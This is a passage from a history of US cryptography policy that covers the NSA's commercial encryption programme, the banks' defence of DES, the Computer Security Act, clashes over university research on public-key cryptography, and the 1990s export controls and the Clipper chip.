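An approved firm then went through seven steps, from first contact with the NSA to production. The agency approved the project, transferred the technology under a written agreement, settled the product's specification, evaluated the result and endorsed it. The NSA could therefore reject a project before the firm received the technology, whereas with DES the government had first seen many products when they were finished.

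The Munich manufacturer would have failed the first condition and would have had no published cipher to build from instead. Software makers could not take part either, because a program has no protective coating. The eleven module makers received enough information to manufacture the modules, but the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that even they knew all the reasons behind the ciphers' design.

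The agency defended the programme as good for competition. More than 13,000 American facilities already had the necessary clearance, and by November 1986 the agency had about 40 partnerships with manufacturers. It wanted firms to compete on equipment because that would lower prices. It told the Office of Technology Assessment that competition between ciphers did not reduce costs and could have "a deleterious effect on national security". This suggests that the agency wanted to keep control of cipher design as well as protect users from attacks on DES.

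Some smaller firms feared that they would have to buy modules from large companies that sold competing equipment. IBM, Intel, Motorola, AT&T and GTE were on both the list of validated DES makers and the list of module makers. Western Digital, Advanced Micro Devices, Texas Instruments and Racal-Milgo were only on the DES list. The NSA offered to help makers of DES components produce replacement chips that would fit the same sockets, but none showed interest.

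The programme's main weakness was that DES remained public and legal, so the NSA could regain control over who built encryption equipment only if customers chose its modules. Private demand was uncertain. In July 1986 the agency ordered 49,640 STU-III secure telephones, a new model that used other secret NSA ciphers. Only 300 were the type intended for unclassified information. The makers still regarded the private market as "embryonic".

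### Why banks objected

American banks had the most to lose from a change. They used DES to protect customers' PINs and to detect changes in payment orders. The sending bank used DES and a secret key to calculate a short code from the whole order, and the receiving bank repeated the calculation. If a thief had changed $1,900 to $9,100 on the way, the two codes would almost certainly differ. In 1984 the two main American networks for large payments carried about $668 billion a day.

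The American Bankers Association said the industry had already invested years of work and several million dollars in DES equipment. The association spent 16 months, from October 1985 to February 1987, explaining the banks' needs to the NSA.

International payments were a more basic difficulty, since both ends of a connection need the same cipher. The NSA's first announcement barred the Type 2 modules from use abroad and from equipment for foreign organisations. Under that rule, a bank in Chicago could not have used them to protect a payment all the way to an independent bank in Frankfurt. Smid and Branstad expected that such connections might need a gateway between countries, where a device would decrypt each message and encrypt it again with another cipher. Both banks would have had to trust whoever ran the gateway. Some foreign banks and governments would also have refused to depend on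 one or a few American ciphers, even if the NSA had allowed their export.

Keys were another obstacle. The banks expected the NSA to control the keys for the new modules, which they considered an unacceptable transfer of their responsibility to a government agency. Some critics feared that a secret court order might require the agency to keep certain users' keys so that it could read their messages. Experts told the Office of Technology Assessment that a central office could distribute keys without being able to read the traffic, but the NSA had not said whether it would use such a method.

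The banks also had support from the Treasury, which had ruled in 1984 that all its electronic payments must carry authentication codes by 1988, and which certified only equipment that used DES. In February 1987 the NSA agreed to support the financial industry's use of DES until an acceptable replacement was available. The agreement kept the largest group of civilian users out of the new programme.

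### From NSDD-145 to the Computer Security Act

The NSA's authority over civilian products came from the White House. In 1977 President Carter divided responsibility for protecting unclassified communications between the Defense and Commerce Departments and asked them for a joint policy on cryptography. They could not agree, as Defense wanted to continue the controls on patents, exports and technical data and Commerce wanted to minimise them. A contractor's study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, criticised a policy that assumed a conflict between national security and civilian cryptography. Budget cuts ended NTIA's part in the work in 1982.

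In September 1984, President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) put the Defense Department in charge of security for government communications and computers, including systems that held sensitive but unclassified information. It made the NSA's director the national manager for this work and allowed the agency to advise and assist private companies. In practice, the NSA also took over the National Bureau of Standards' role in certifying DES, which put it in a position to announce a replacement.

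Another directive in October 1986 extended controls on "sensitive" information to government systems and commercial databases. Scientists, civil-liberties groups and businesses protested so strongly that the White House withdrew it in March 1987, during hearings in Congress. The dispute over DES added to the pressure for a law. The bill before Congress separated civilian from military responsibilities. But the Office of Technology Assessment warned that American intelligence might suffer if civilian work on encryption went ahead without the NSA.

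The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the bureau, soon renamed NIST, responsible for standards and product evaluation for unclassified federal systems. As part of the Commerce Department, the bureau had to consider business interests, which the NSA did not. But the office had criticised the bill for providing no means of supporting unclassified research, and the bureau had always relied on the NSA to judge ciphers. In a 1989 memorandum, the two agencies agreed that the NSA would give technical assistance and that a joint working group would discuss matters of common interest. The act gave the bureau the final decision but left it dependent on the NSA's expertise.

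The bureau had meanwhile asked for comments on the future of DES. Of 33 replies, 31 supported keeping it for another five years, and many said no adequate alternative existed. The Secretary of Commerce reaffirmed the standard in January 1988, the month the NSA's endorsements ended. Federal agencies could get waivers to use the NSA's modules instead if the modules offered equivalent cost and performance. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard Fact Sheet*, guidance on using the Type 2 devices was still only planned for 1990.

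The act did not change the export rules. An American company could again rely on a civilian agency to support DES at home, but it still needed a State Department licence and, in practice, the NSA's consent to sell DES devices abroad.

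## Attempts to restrict university research, 1975 to 1982

Export licences and NSA endorsements gave the government leverage over companies that sold encryption equipment. University researchers sold nothing, but they had begun to publish ideas that manufacturers anywhere could use. The most important was public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford introduced in "New Directions in Cryptography" in November 1976. Over the next few years, officials tried to gain some control over this research through grants, patent law, a proposed statute and finally persuasion.

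### Public-key cryptography

With a cipher such as DES, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, and someone has to get it to both of them beforehand. Ten people who want to write to each other privately need 45 keys, one for each pair, and a thousand people need 499,500. A central office can save most of this work by issuing a key whenever two users want to communicate, but whoever runs the office can then read their messages. Armies had couriers and key centres they trusted, but two companies that had never dealt with each other had no such arrangements.

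In public-key cryptography, each user has two keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Diffie and Hellman described this idea and gave a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical cipher of this kind, now called RSA after their initials.

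1. The receiver chooses two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and multiplies them to get 22.
2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 1 × 10 = 10.
3. She chooses 3, which has no factor in common with 10. She then looks for a number that, multiplied by 3 and divided by 10, leaves a remainder of 1. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21.
4. She publishes 22 and 3, and keeps 7 secret.
5. The sender wants to send the number 4. He cubes it to get 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20.
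6. The receiver raises 20 to the seventh power, which gives 1,280,000,000, and divides by 22. The remainder is 4, the original message.

The method works because the remainders repeat every ten steps when a number's successive powers are divided by 22. Cubing a number and then raising the result to the seventh power gives the number's 21st power, which is twenty steps after the first and so leaves the same remainder as the number itself.

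An eavesdropper who knows 22 and 3 can find the secret 7 by factoring 22 into 2 and 11. Real users choose primes of about a hundred digits or more. Multiplying two such primes is easy, but nobody in 1977 knew a practical way to recover them from the product.

The receiver can also use her secret number to sign a message. To sign the message 4, she raises it to the seventh power, divides by 22 and attaches the remainder, 16. Anyone can then cube 16, divide by 22 and get a remainder of 4, which indicates that the signer knew the secret number. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, credits the 1976 paper with introducing both public-key cryptography and digital signatures, the basis of most security protocols in regular use.

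A thousand users now need only a thousand pairs of keys, and they can list the public keys in a directory. Someone still has to check that each key belongs to the person named beside it, because an impostor could list his own key under a bank's name. But the directory's keeper never holds the private keys, so he can't read messages simply by recording them.

British government mathematicians had discovered public-key encryption earlier, though not digital signatures. James Ellis of GCHQ described the idea in 1970 as "non-secret encryption." In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a method that was essentially RSA, and Malcolm Williamson soon found one like Diffie and Hellman's for agreeing on a key. GCHQ revealed none of this until 1997. Secrecy kept it almost seven years ahead on the idea and about four on the cipher, until people with no access to its work solved the same problem.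 According to an NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although it acknowledged that they had used no classified material.

### Grants from the National Science Foundation

Hellman had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that pays for much American university research. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that in 1975 another NSF grantee asked whether the NSA alone had the legal authority to fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for thinking that it did.

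In the spring of 1977 the NSA sent two officials, David Boak and Cecil Corry, to see John Pasta, who directed the National Science Foundation's computer research. The foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals, but would not accept a recommendation against a project unless the agency gave its reasons. Pasta thought academic freedom was at stake, according to Johnson, and refused to let the NSA control future grants.

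Reviewing proposals was of limited use, since a proposal can't describe a discovery the researcher hasn't made yet. The NSA had reviewed and approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's own history, his wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The Office of Naval Research had also helped fund RSA. Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, visited the head of that office, who promised to consult the NSA on future proposals.

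The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants, although some officials had expressed concern about particular proposals. The foundation wanted the NSA's comments because it knew of no other competent cipher experts in the government. The committee's conclusion is consistent with what the foundation did, but it is weaker evidence of what the NSA wanted, since the agency's own history suggests that it would have tried to stop Rivest's grant if it had foreseen the result.

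### The Meyer letter and the Cornell symposium

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on information theory at Cornell University. Meyer warned that ITAR covered technical articles on encryption, and that the institute and its authors might be breaking the law by publishing them without government approval. He named no authors but listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. He added that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect".

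Meyer wrote as a member of the institute, on plain paper and from his home address. The institute sent the letter to members without comment. The journalists Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata of *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Shapley argued that the agency was harassing researchers in a way it could later deny.

The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, without prompting from any NSA official. Johnson agrees in his internal history, but adds that Meyer had already promoted the same idea inside the agency, where officials were considering several ways to keep cryptography from becoming public. So Meyer was probably not following orders, but his views were in line with thinking at the agency.

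Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Hellman said he had already asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but the agency would not tell him. Schwartz considered three possible legal grounds for stopping the papers.

- The executive order on classified information did not seem to apply, because the research was unclassified.
- The Atomic Energy Act did not seem to apply either.
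- The Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the law by then behind ITAR, might apply if a court treated a public lecture as an export of arms. But a prosecution under this reading might fail under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

Schwartz concluded that the researchers could lawfully publish. Hellman recalled that Schwartz also warned them that Stanford would defend them in court but could not pay their fines or go to prison for them.

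The symposium began three days later. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig were due to present their own papers, but Schwartz advised against it. The students were not university employees, so Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal costs, and a long case would harm a new graduate more than a tenured professor. They wanted to speak anyway but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

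The letter probably increased interest in the work it was meant to restrain. *Scientific American* had described RSA that August, and 7,000 readers wrote to MIT for the technical report. The Senate committee rejected the charge of government harassment but acknowledged that vague federal rules created uncertainty that was bad for research. A professor with a university lawyer could take the legal risk more easily than a student without one.

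### Secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

Patent law gave officials a much clearer power. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act. The order barred him from disclosing the invention's principles to anyone except federal agents. Wallerstein notes that the office gave no reasons and did not say how long the order would last or whether Davida could appeal.

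Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order after applying for a patent on an inexpensive voice scrambler. They planned to sell the device, so the order threatened their business as well as their freedom to publish.

Both cases drew protests and wide press coverage. The government lifted the order on Davida in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler that October. The orders were lawful, but officials withdrew them after the publicity, so the inventors did not need to win in court. An order would have been pointless against public-key cryptography, which was already in print.

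The NSA sometimes argued for openness in later patent cases. Johnson mentions an application by Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, that the government had put under a secrecy order. The NSA helped get the order lifted, and Shamir thanked the agency.

### The dispute over Adleman's grant

In September 1978 Richard Atkinson, the NSF's director, suggested that the NSA start its own small programme for unclassified research. He hoped the two agencies could divide the field. In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had concluded that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it invited both men to seek NSA support instead.

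Adleman protested because he feared that the NSA would classify his work if it funded him. According to the National Research Council, the NSA had offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography, which would have let it review every proposal to decide whether the work should be secret. The White House decided that both the NSA and the National Science Foundation should continue to fund the subject.

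The foundation could not classify anything itself, but an executive order on classified information required it to refer any work by its grantees that might need classification to an agency that could. It approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 on terms that reflected this duty. He had to report any results that might need classification, let the foundation review them before publication, and wait up to 60 days for a decision.

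MIT objected to these terms for Rivest's grant. It considered them unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. After negotiations over the wording, Rivest received his grant in September 1981. A new executive order in April 1982 required grantees to protect information that they believed needed classification. Wallerstein points out that this left the first judgement to the researcher.

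The NSA made the first award under its own programme in the financial year 1982. Hellman was among the first to apply.

### The Justice Department's opinion

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the Justice Department whether the government could use ITAR against researchers like Hellman. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 11 May 1978 in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. According to a summary, the opinion concluded that the licensing rules were unconstitutional as applied to privately developed ideas about cryptography, because they imposed a prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before publishing) without adequate safeguards.

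In 1981 the office distinguished more precisely between speech and trade. The government could require a licence from an American firm that helped a foreign company develop sensitive technology, as a federal appeals court had held in the Edler Industries case. But it could not normally require one from a university lecturer merely because a foreigner in the audience might take the information home. An exception might exist for something like a grave and immediate threat to national security.

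The opinion greatly weakened Meyer's argument, but it was advice to the government and did not bind the courts. The State Department was also slow to change its rules. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) found that a new draft was an improvement but still raised serious constitutional problems in a significant class of cases. Researchers therefore had a good legal argument but no settled right, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had to take the question to court in the 1990s.

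### From a draft law to voluntary review

After the uproar over Meyer's letter, Inman asked a committee of senior NSA officials what the agency should do about public cryptography. The committee gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers and companies to cooperate voluntarily. The agency's G Group preferred to do nothing because it worried that any public debate would alert foreign governments, especially in the Third World, to weaknesses in their ciphers and lead them to buy better equipment.

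Inman first tried to get a law passed. Daniel Silver, the NSA's chief lawyer, drafted a Cryptologic Information Protection Act that would have created a board with the power to restrict sensitive information for up to five years. Violators could have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Congress showed no interest, and a House subcommittee under Richardson Preyer held critical hearings on the NSA's dealings with universities. The witnesses included Davida and the historian David Kahn.

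Inman had more success when he went to the universities himself. At Berkeley, he and a group of hostile professors talked past each other for an hour. Then Michael Heyman, the vice-chancellor, asked the professors to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger, and to say how they would deal with it. The group began to discuss possible compromises. The professors wanted an intermediary that both sides trusted, and Atkinson suggested the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges.

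In 1980 the council set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group first considered compulsory review of every cryptography paper, but rejected it. The members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system, so they recommended a trial of the following procedure.

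1. The NSA, after consulting the professional societies, announces which subjects concern it and invites authors to submit papers.
2. An author who agrees sends the paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA promptly returns the paper with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and explains them as far as it can.
4. If the author disagrees, he can ask for the opinion of a five-member committee. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
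5. The author and the journal make the final decision. They can ignore both the NSA and the committee.

Nobody needed permission to publish under this procedure, so Johnson is wrong to call it prior restraint in the legal sense. Hellman voted for it because he had come to believe that the government had a legitimate interest in the subject. Davida voted against it and wrote a minority report. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in actual cipher systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

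The NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982. It thought two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Participation was considerable for a field of only a few dozen people who published fewer than 100 papers a year. But the small number of objections is not evidence that the system protected any secrets, since authors with the most sensitive results were free not to take part.

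Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true. In 1996 the National Research Council reported that the arrangement still existed, that the NSA had requested only a few changes, and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. Inman, however, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Perhaps the procedure remained available after most researchers had stopped using it.

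The NSA itself was not satisfied, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might reach a journal's reviewers before the agency had read it. Review before submission would not have entirely solved this problem. Hellman observed that researchers who were kept from publishing a paper would "give 100 talks" about it first.

### Inman's case and Hellman's reply

Inman took his argument to the public in January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director. He said the agency would not be in the signals intelligence business if it did not at least occasionally break ciphers, and that uncontrolled publication could end some of those successes. He accepted that the government should usually leave research alone, but wanted it to be able to restrict the most sensitive results.

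The case for restraint rested on specific risks. A paper might give foreign governments a cipher that the NSA could not break, show them that their existing ciphers were weak, or help them attack American ones. The United States still used some cipher equipment from soon after the Second World War, and in 1982 the NSA was working on systems meant to last until 2030. One paper could therefore shorten the life of machines that had taken years to build and distribute, and nobody could withdraw the paper afterwards. Inman also thought the public would lose little from restriction. He later recalled that governments bought most of the encryption equipment in the 1970s, and that the other early customers he knew of were drug dealers.

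Inman could not give examples in public, because naming a cipher that the NSA could break would have led its owner to replace it. Later revelations about Crypto AG provide an example. Jürg Spörndli found a weakness in the HC-500 a month after the speech, probably just after attending Hellman's seminar. This supports Inman's claim that open research endangered real sources of intelligence. But it also shows that he wanted to protect, among other things, deliberately weakened machines, whose buyers had good reason to want such research.

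Hellman had set out his reply in his 1977 memorandum to Stanford's lawyer. He agreed that secrecy about cryptography had been enormously useful in the Second World War, but argued that computers had since created a commercial need for cryptography. Companies and citizens were putting more and more of their affairs into machines that thieves, and possibly a future police state, could search. He therefore considered poor commercial cryptography itself a threat to national security. The government was not going to supply the protection, he argued, so someone outside it had to do the research.

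Inman and Hellman disagreed mainly about how soon ordinary people would need encryption, and each was partly right. Foreign governments adopted the new methods much more slowly than Inman had feared, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had expected. The slow demand also delayed the public benefits Hellman had predicted. By 2014, after thieves had stolen parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter, Inman agreed with Hellman about the danger. He said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly strong cryptography could reach companies as well as the government. Hellman regretted that he had followed his ego during the dispute instead of trying to understand both sides.

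### A proposal for other sciences

Inman moved to the Central Intelligence Agency as deputy director, and in 1982 he proposed extending prepublication review to other fields. *Classifying Science* (Inman, 1982) proposed that reviewers consider possible harm to the nation both before research began and before publication. His examples of sensitive subjects included computer hardware and software, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing methods. He named the review system for cryptography as a model, and wanted quick appeals and compensation for researchers whose work the government restricted.

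He also answered some likely objections. Scientists already accepted limits on publication when a company paid for their work and wanted to protect a trade secret, so he did not see why national security should count for less. Critics complained that the government never proved its case. He replied that the proof was often more sensitive than the research, and suggested that congressional committees could examine it in private. He warned that if serious harm occurred first, the government might overreact.

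William Carey, executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, replied to Inman in the same magazine. He called the plan open-ended censorship and predicted that officials who did not understand the research would search proposals for key words and restrict them on that basis alone. He blamed this sort of control for the weakness of much Soviet science. Carey ignored the appeals Inman had offered, but he was right that the plan was too broad, because its list of subjects had no clear limit. He was more open to a narrow rule, and wrote that if cryptography deserved the special secrecy that nuclear weapons had, the government should make that case to Congress.

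In the spring of 1982, amid such calls for tighter controls, the National Academy of Sciences appointed a panel on the subject, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. Atkinson was a member, and Frank Press, who had requested the 1978 legal opinion, was now the academy's president. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained much American technology, a lot of it with military uses, but found that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the loss. It preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead through faster research, to security by secrecy.

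The panel recommended no restrictions on university research unless a technology met all four of these conditions.

- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved methods of production.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other source was a friendly country with equally secure controls.

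For any government-funded work that met these conditions without needing classification, the panel would have let the funding agency see a paper 60 days before publication and request changes, but not require them.

The National Academies panel doubted that voluntary review would suit most other fields. Wallerstein, who wrote the panel's case study of cryptography, explained that the field was unusual because it had few researchers, most of whom knew each other, and few problem papers. The NSA also understood the subject well because it used cryptography itself. Officials reviewing papers on lasers or computer chips would have to judge far more research, often with less expertise.

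GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography shows how hard the fourth condition could be to apply. In 1976 an American official without access to British secrets might have thought that the idea existed only at Stanford. The third condition left out much of what worried the NSA, which expected its greatest losses in less advanced countries. The panel concentrated on the Soviet Union, but it acknowledged that problems with the Third World might eventually become more important and recommended a separate study of them.

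## Why export limits on encryption were abandoned, 1989 to 2000

By 1989 the US government had settled for voluntary review of university papers on cryptography, but it still decided which encryption products companies could sell abroad. Over the next decade encryption became a feature of ordinary software, such as email programs and web browsers. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most of that software with keys of any length.

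### Encryption as software

Software was harder to control than cipher machines because it cost almost nothing to copy and was hard to spot. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of its report to Congress on cryptography policy, notes that a floppy disk containing a cipher looks like any other floppy disk, and that a telephone line can carry the disk's contents abroad.

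Foreign firms could build a published cipher such as DES themselves, as Nixdorf had. An American company could also legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which could add a cipher and sell the result from a country with weaker controls. In response, the State Department and the NSA claimed control over programs that contained no encryption if users could plug a cipher into them, although ITAR did not mention such programs.

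But most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or word processor, and American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales. The government could therefore still influence what most people used by putting conditions on a few large companies.

### The 40-bit and 512-bit limits

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on an easier export route for mass-market programs. A program that met certain conditions moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, and officials then reviewed it once instead of licensing each sale.

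- The program used RC2 or RC4, two secret ciphers belonging to the company RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key.
- If it used a public key to send the 40-bit key, the public key had no more than 512 bits.
- Neither the user nor another program could change the cipher or lengthen the keys.
- The program correctly enciphered test data that the State Department supplied.

The two limits applied to different parts of the same connection. A customer's browser and an online shop start with no shared secret, so the browser creates a session key and sends it to the shop encrypted with the shop's public RSA key. An eavesdropper can read one session by trying every possible session key, or read every session that relies on the shop's RSA key by factoring the number in it. Factoring a 512-bit number, which has about 155 digits, is far quicker than trying 2<sup>512</sup> possibilities, so an RSA key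 has to be much longer than a session key to give the same protection.

The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke the 40-bit encryption on a fictitious order to Netscape's online shop, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers for eight days. The following January, an undergraduate at MIT did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. It tested 830,000 keys a second and would have needed at most 15 days.

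The export rules let banks use ciphers of any strength for money transactions, and officials usually let American companies' foreign subsidiaries use more than 40 bits. Banks were the main customers for encryption when the government introduced their exemption, so it met most of the demand. It became less adequate once ordinary shops began to take orders online.

### Why Americans received the weak version

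The limits did not apply to sales inside the United States, but many Americans got 40-bit encryption anyway. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser that supported keys of 128 bits or more. Foreigners could download the free internet version, so Netscape limited it to the strength allowed for export. Most American users chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace if they knew about it and took the trouble.

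Writing separate domestic and export versions of a cipher cost little compared with marketing, distributing and supporting two products, which also had to work with each other. Diffie and Landau add that when a company sold a stronger version at home, foreign customers knew theirs was inferior. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so few could ignore foreign buyers, and few American customers wanted security enough to pay for a separate product.

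The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told the National Research Council that export controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sales in the United States. The government had never asked Congress to restrict domestic encryption, but the export rules partly had that effect.

Companies also disliked the uncertainty of licensing, which could depend on foreign policy as well as on the cipher. An American bank wanted encryption equipment to protect its branch in China, but the law treated such equipment as arms. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

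### PGP and the printed source code

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email using public-key cryptography and keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for possible export violations. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining its decision.

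Export licensing depended on exporters who wanted to make money and could lose a licence. Zimmermann was giving his program away, and punishing him would not have recalled any copies. The National Research Council thought officials were worried less about the program than about its growing number of users, because two copies abroad posed no plausible threat but 20 million might. The export rules did not depend on the number of users, so prosecutors had to treat a single posting as the offence.

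While the investigation continued, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and computers translate into a working program. It printed the code in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not object. Diffie and Landau suggest this is why prosecutors dropped the case, although the grand jury gave no reasons.

In 1994, the engineer Philip Karn tested the distinction between printed code and software. He asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained source code, and a disk with the same code. The department allowed the book but not the disk. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book. The National Research Council gave the best argument for the decision: typing in the code took time and introduced errors, and several small obstacles together might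 stop some adversaries.

American export rules were a small obstacle for anyone competent. In 1998 they prevented the electronic export of source code for a machine that could break DES, so a research group at the Belgian university KU Leuven scanned the code from a printed book, according to COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code*.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone encryption device that used DES. The government feared that a mass market for such devices would defeat wiretaps, and in April 1993 it proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The chip contained Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The government kept a copy of each chip's unique key in two halves, one at NIST and one at the Treasury, an arrangement known as key escrow. With each call, the chip also sent a block of data that let police with legal authority obtain both halves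 and decrypt the conversation.

*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the opposition in detail from the point of view of advocates for strong encryption. The cipher itself, Skipjack, was good. A panel of outside experts estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack by exhaustive key search to fall to the cost of breaking DES at the time. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so the cost of computing had to halve 24 times, and it was halving about every 18 months.

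Only two of the 320 public comments that NIST received were favourable. Critics did not trust the government with the spare keys, and they pointed out that a store of keys would attract thieves. NIST adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could get around the block of data by trial and error and keep Skipjack's protection without giving police access.

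Industry support for Clipper was mixed, although Foley writes that industry leaders supported it. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, yet it belonged to a group of 26 computer companies that criticised the plan. The government had hoped to create a market by buying the chips itself. It had helped DES spread in much the same way, but buyers of DES did not have to give anyone a copy of their keys.

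Officials then used export licences as an incentive. In 1995 they offered easier export of software with 64-bit keys if an approved outside organisation held copies of the keys. In October 1996 they offered two years of 56-bit exports to companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a similar arrangement under a new name. The plan needed other countries to take part, because customers could otherwise buy foreign products that didn't require anyone to hold copies of their keys. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it. A group of American experts, including Blaze and Diffie, warned that storing so many keys would be expensive, complex and less secure.

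### From the State Department to the Commerce Department

The National Research Council published its full report in the summer of 1996. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances, and many had worked in government, so opponents of the controls expected little from the committee. It concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that companies should be able to export DES products easily. It also found that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, which weakened the argument that critics would change their minds if they knew what officials knew.

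In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. The Commerce Department normally had to decide within 120 days, consider whether similar products were available abroad, and accept review by a judge. But the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the new rules for encryption kept many of the old conditions and did not require officials to consider foreign availability. They also gave the Justice Department a vote on policy. Some of the State Department's licensing staff moved to the Commerce Department with the work.

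### The 1998 search for a DES key

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation's (EFF) machine, built for less than $250,000, found a DES key in 56 hours. EFF reported that the machine had taken less than a year to build and tested 88 billion keys a second. The quick result was somewhat lucky, since the key turned up after about a quarter of the possibilities had been searched, and a complete search would have taken nine and a half days. According to EFF (1999), the machine and a worldwide network of computers together found another key the following January in nearly 23 hours, testing 240 billion keys a second.

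Two months after the first search, the government allowed exports of 56-bit products to all but a few countries and dropped its demand for key recovery. It had discussed the change with industry for several months, so the code-breaking machine was probably not the main cause. But the timing made the concession look small, since a civil-liberties group had just shown that it could break the ciphers that companies were now free to export. Customers already wanted 128-bit keys, which required hardly any more computation to use.

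### Foreign products and lost sales

Both sides of the debate argued about what foreign buyers could get elsewhere.

| Who counted | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Information Systems, an American security company | March 1996 | 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones |
| Commerce Department and NSA | January 1996 | No general-purpose foreign software with encryption |
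| Cyberspace Policy Institute, George Washington University | June 1999 | More than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products, in nearly 70 countries |

The 1996 findings are compatible because Trusted Information Systems counted mostly standalone encryption products, while the government looked for programs with built-in encryption, such as word processors. The company also criticized the controls, and had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products for which it had brochures.

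The National Research Council examined some of those brochures and found serious faults in the products. One British product accepted keys as short as one character and advised customers to use at least six. It used only letters and digits and did not distinguish capitals from lowercase, which leaves 36 choices for each character and about 2.2 billion possible six-character keys, equivalent to a 31-bit key. At the MIT student's speed, a computer could try them all in 44 minutes. American products were not necessarily better, so buyers had difficulty judging the quality of both foreign and domestic products. The George Washington University survey later found foreign products comparable to American ones on average.

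Estimates of the cost to American companies varied even more.

| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey by the National Computer Security Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6 to 9 billion | Revenue at risk |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3 to 6 billion for encryption products, and $30 to 60 billion for related computer systems | Revenue at risk in 2000 |
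| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35 to 95 billion | Losses over five years |

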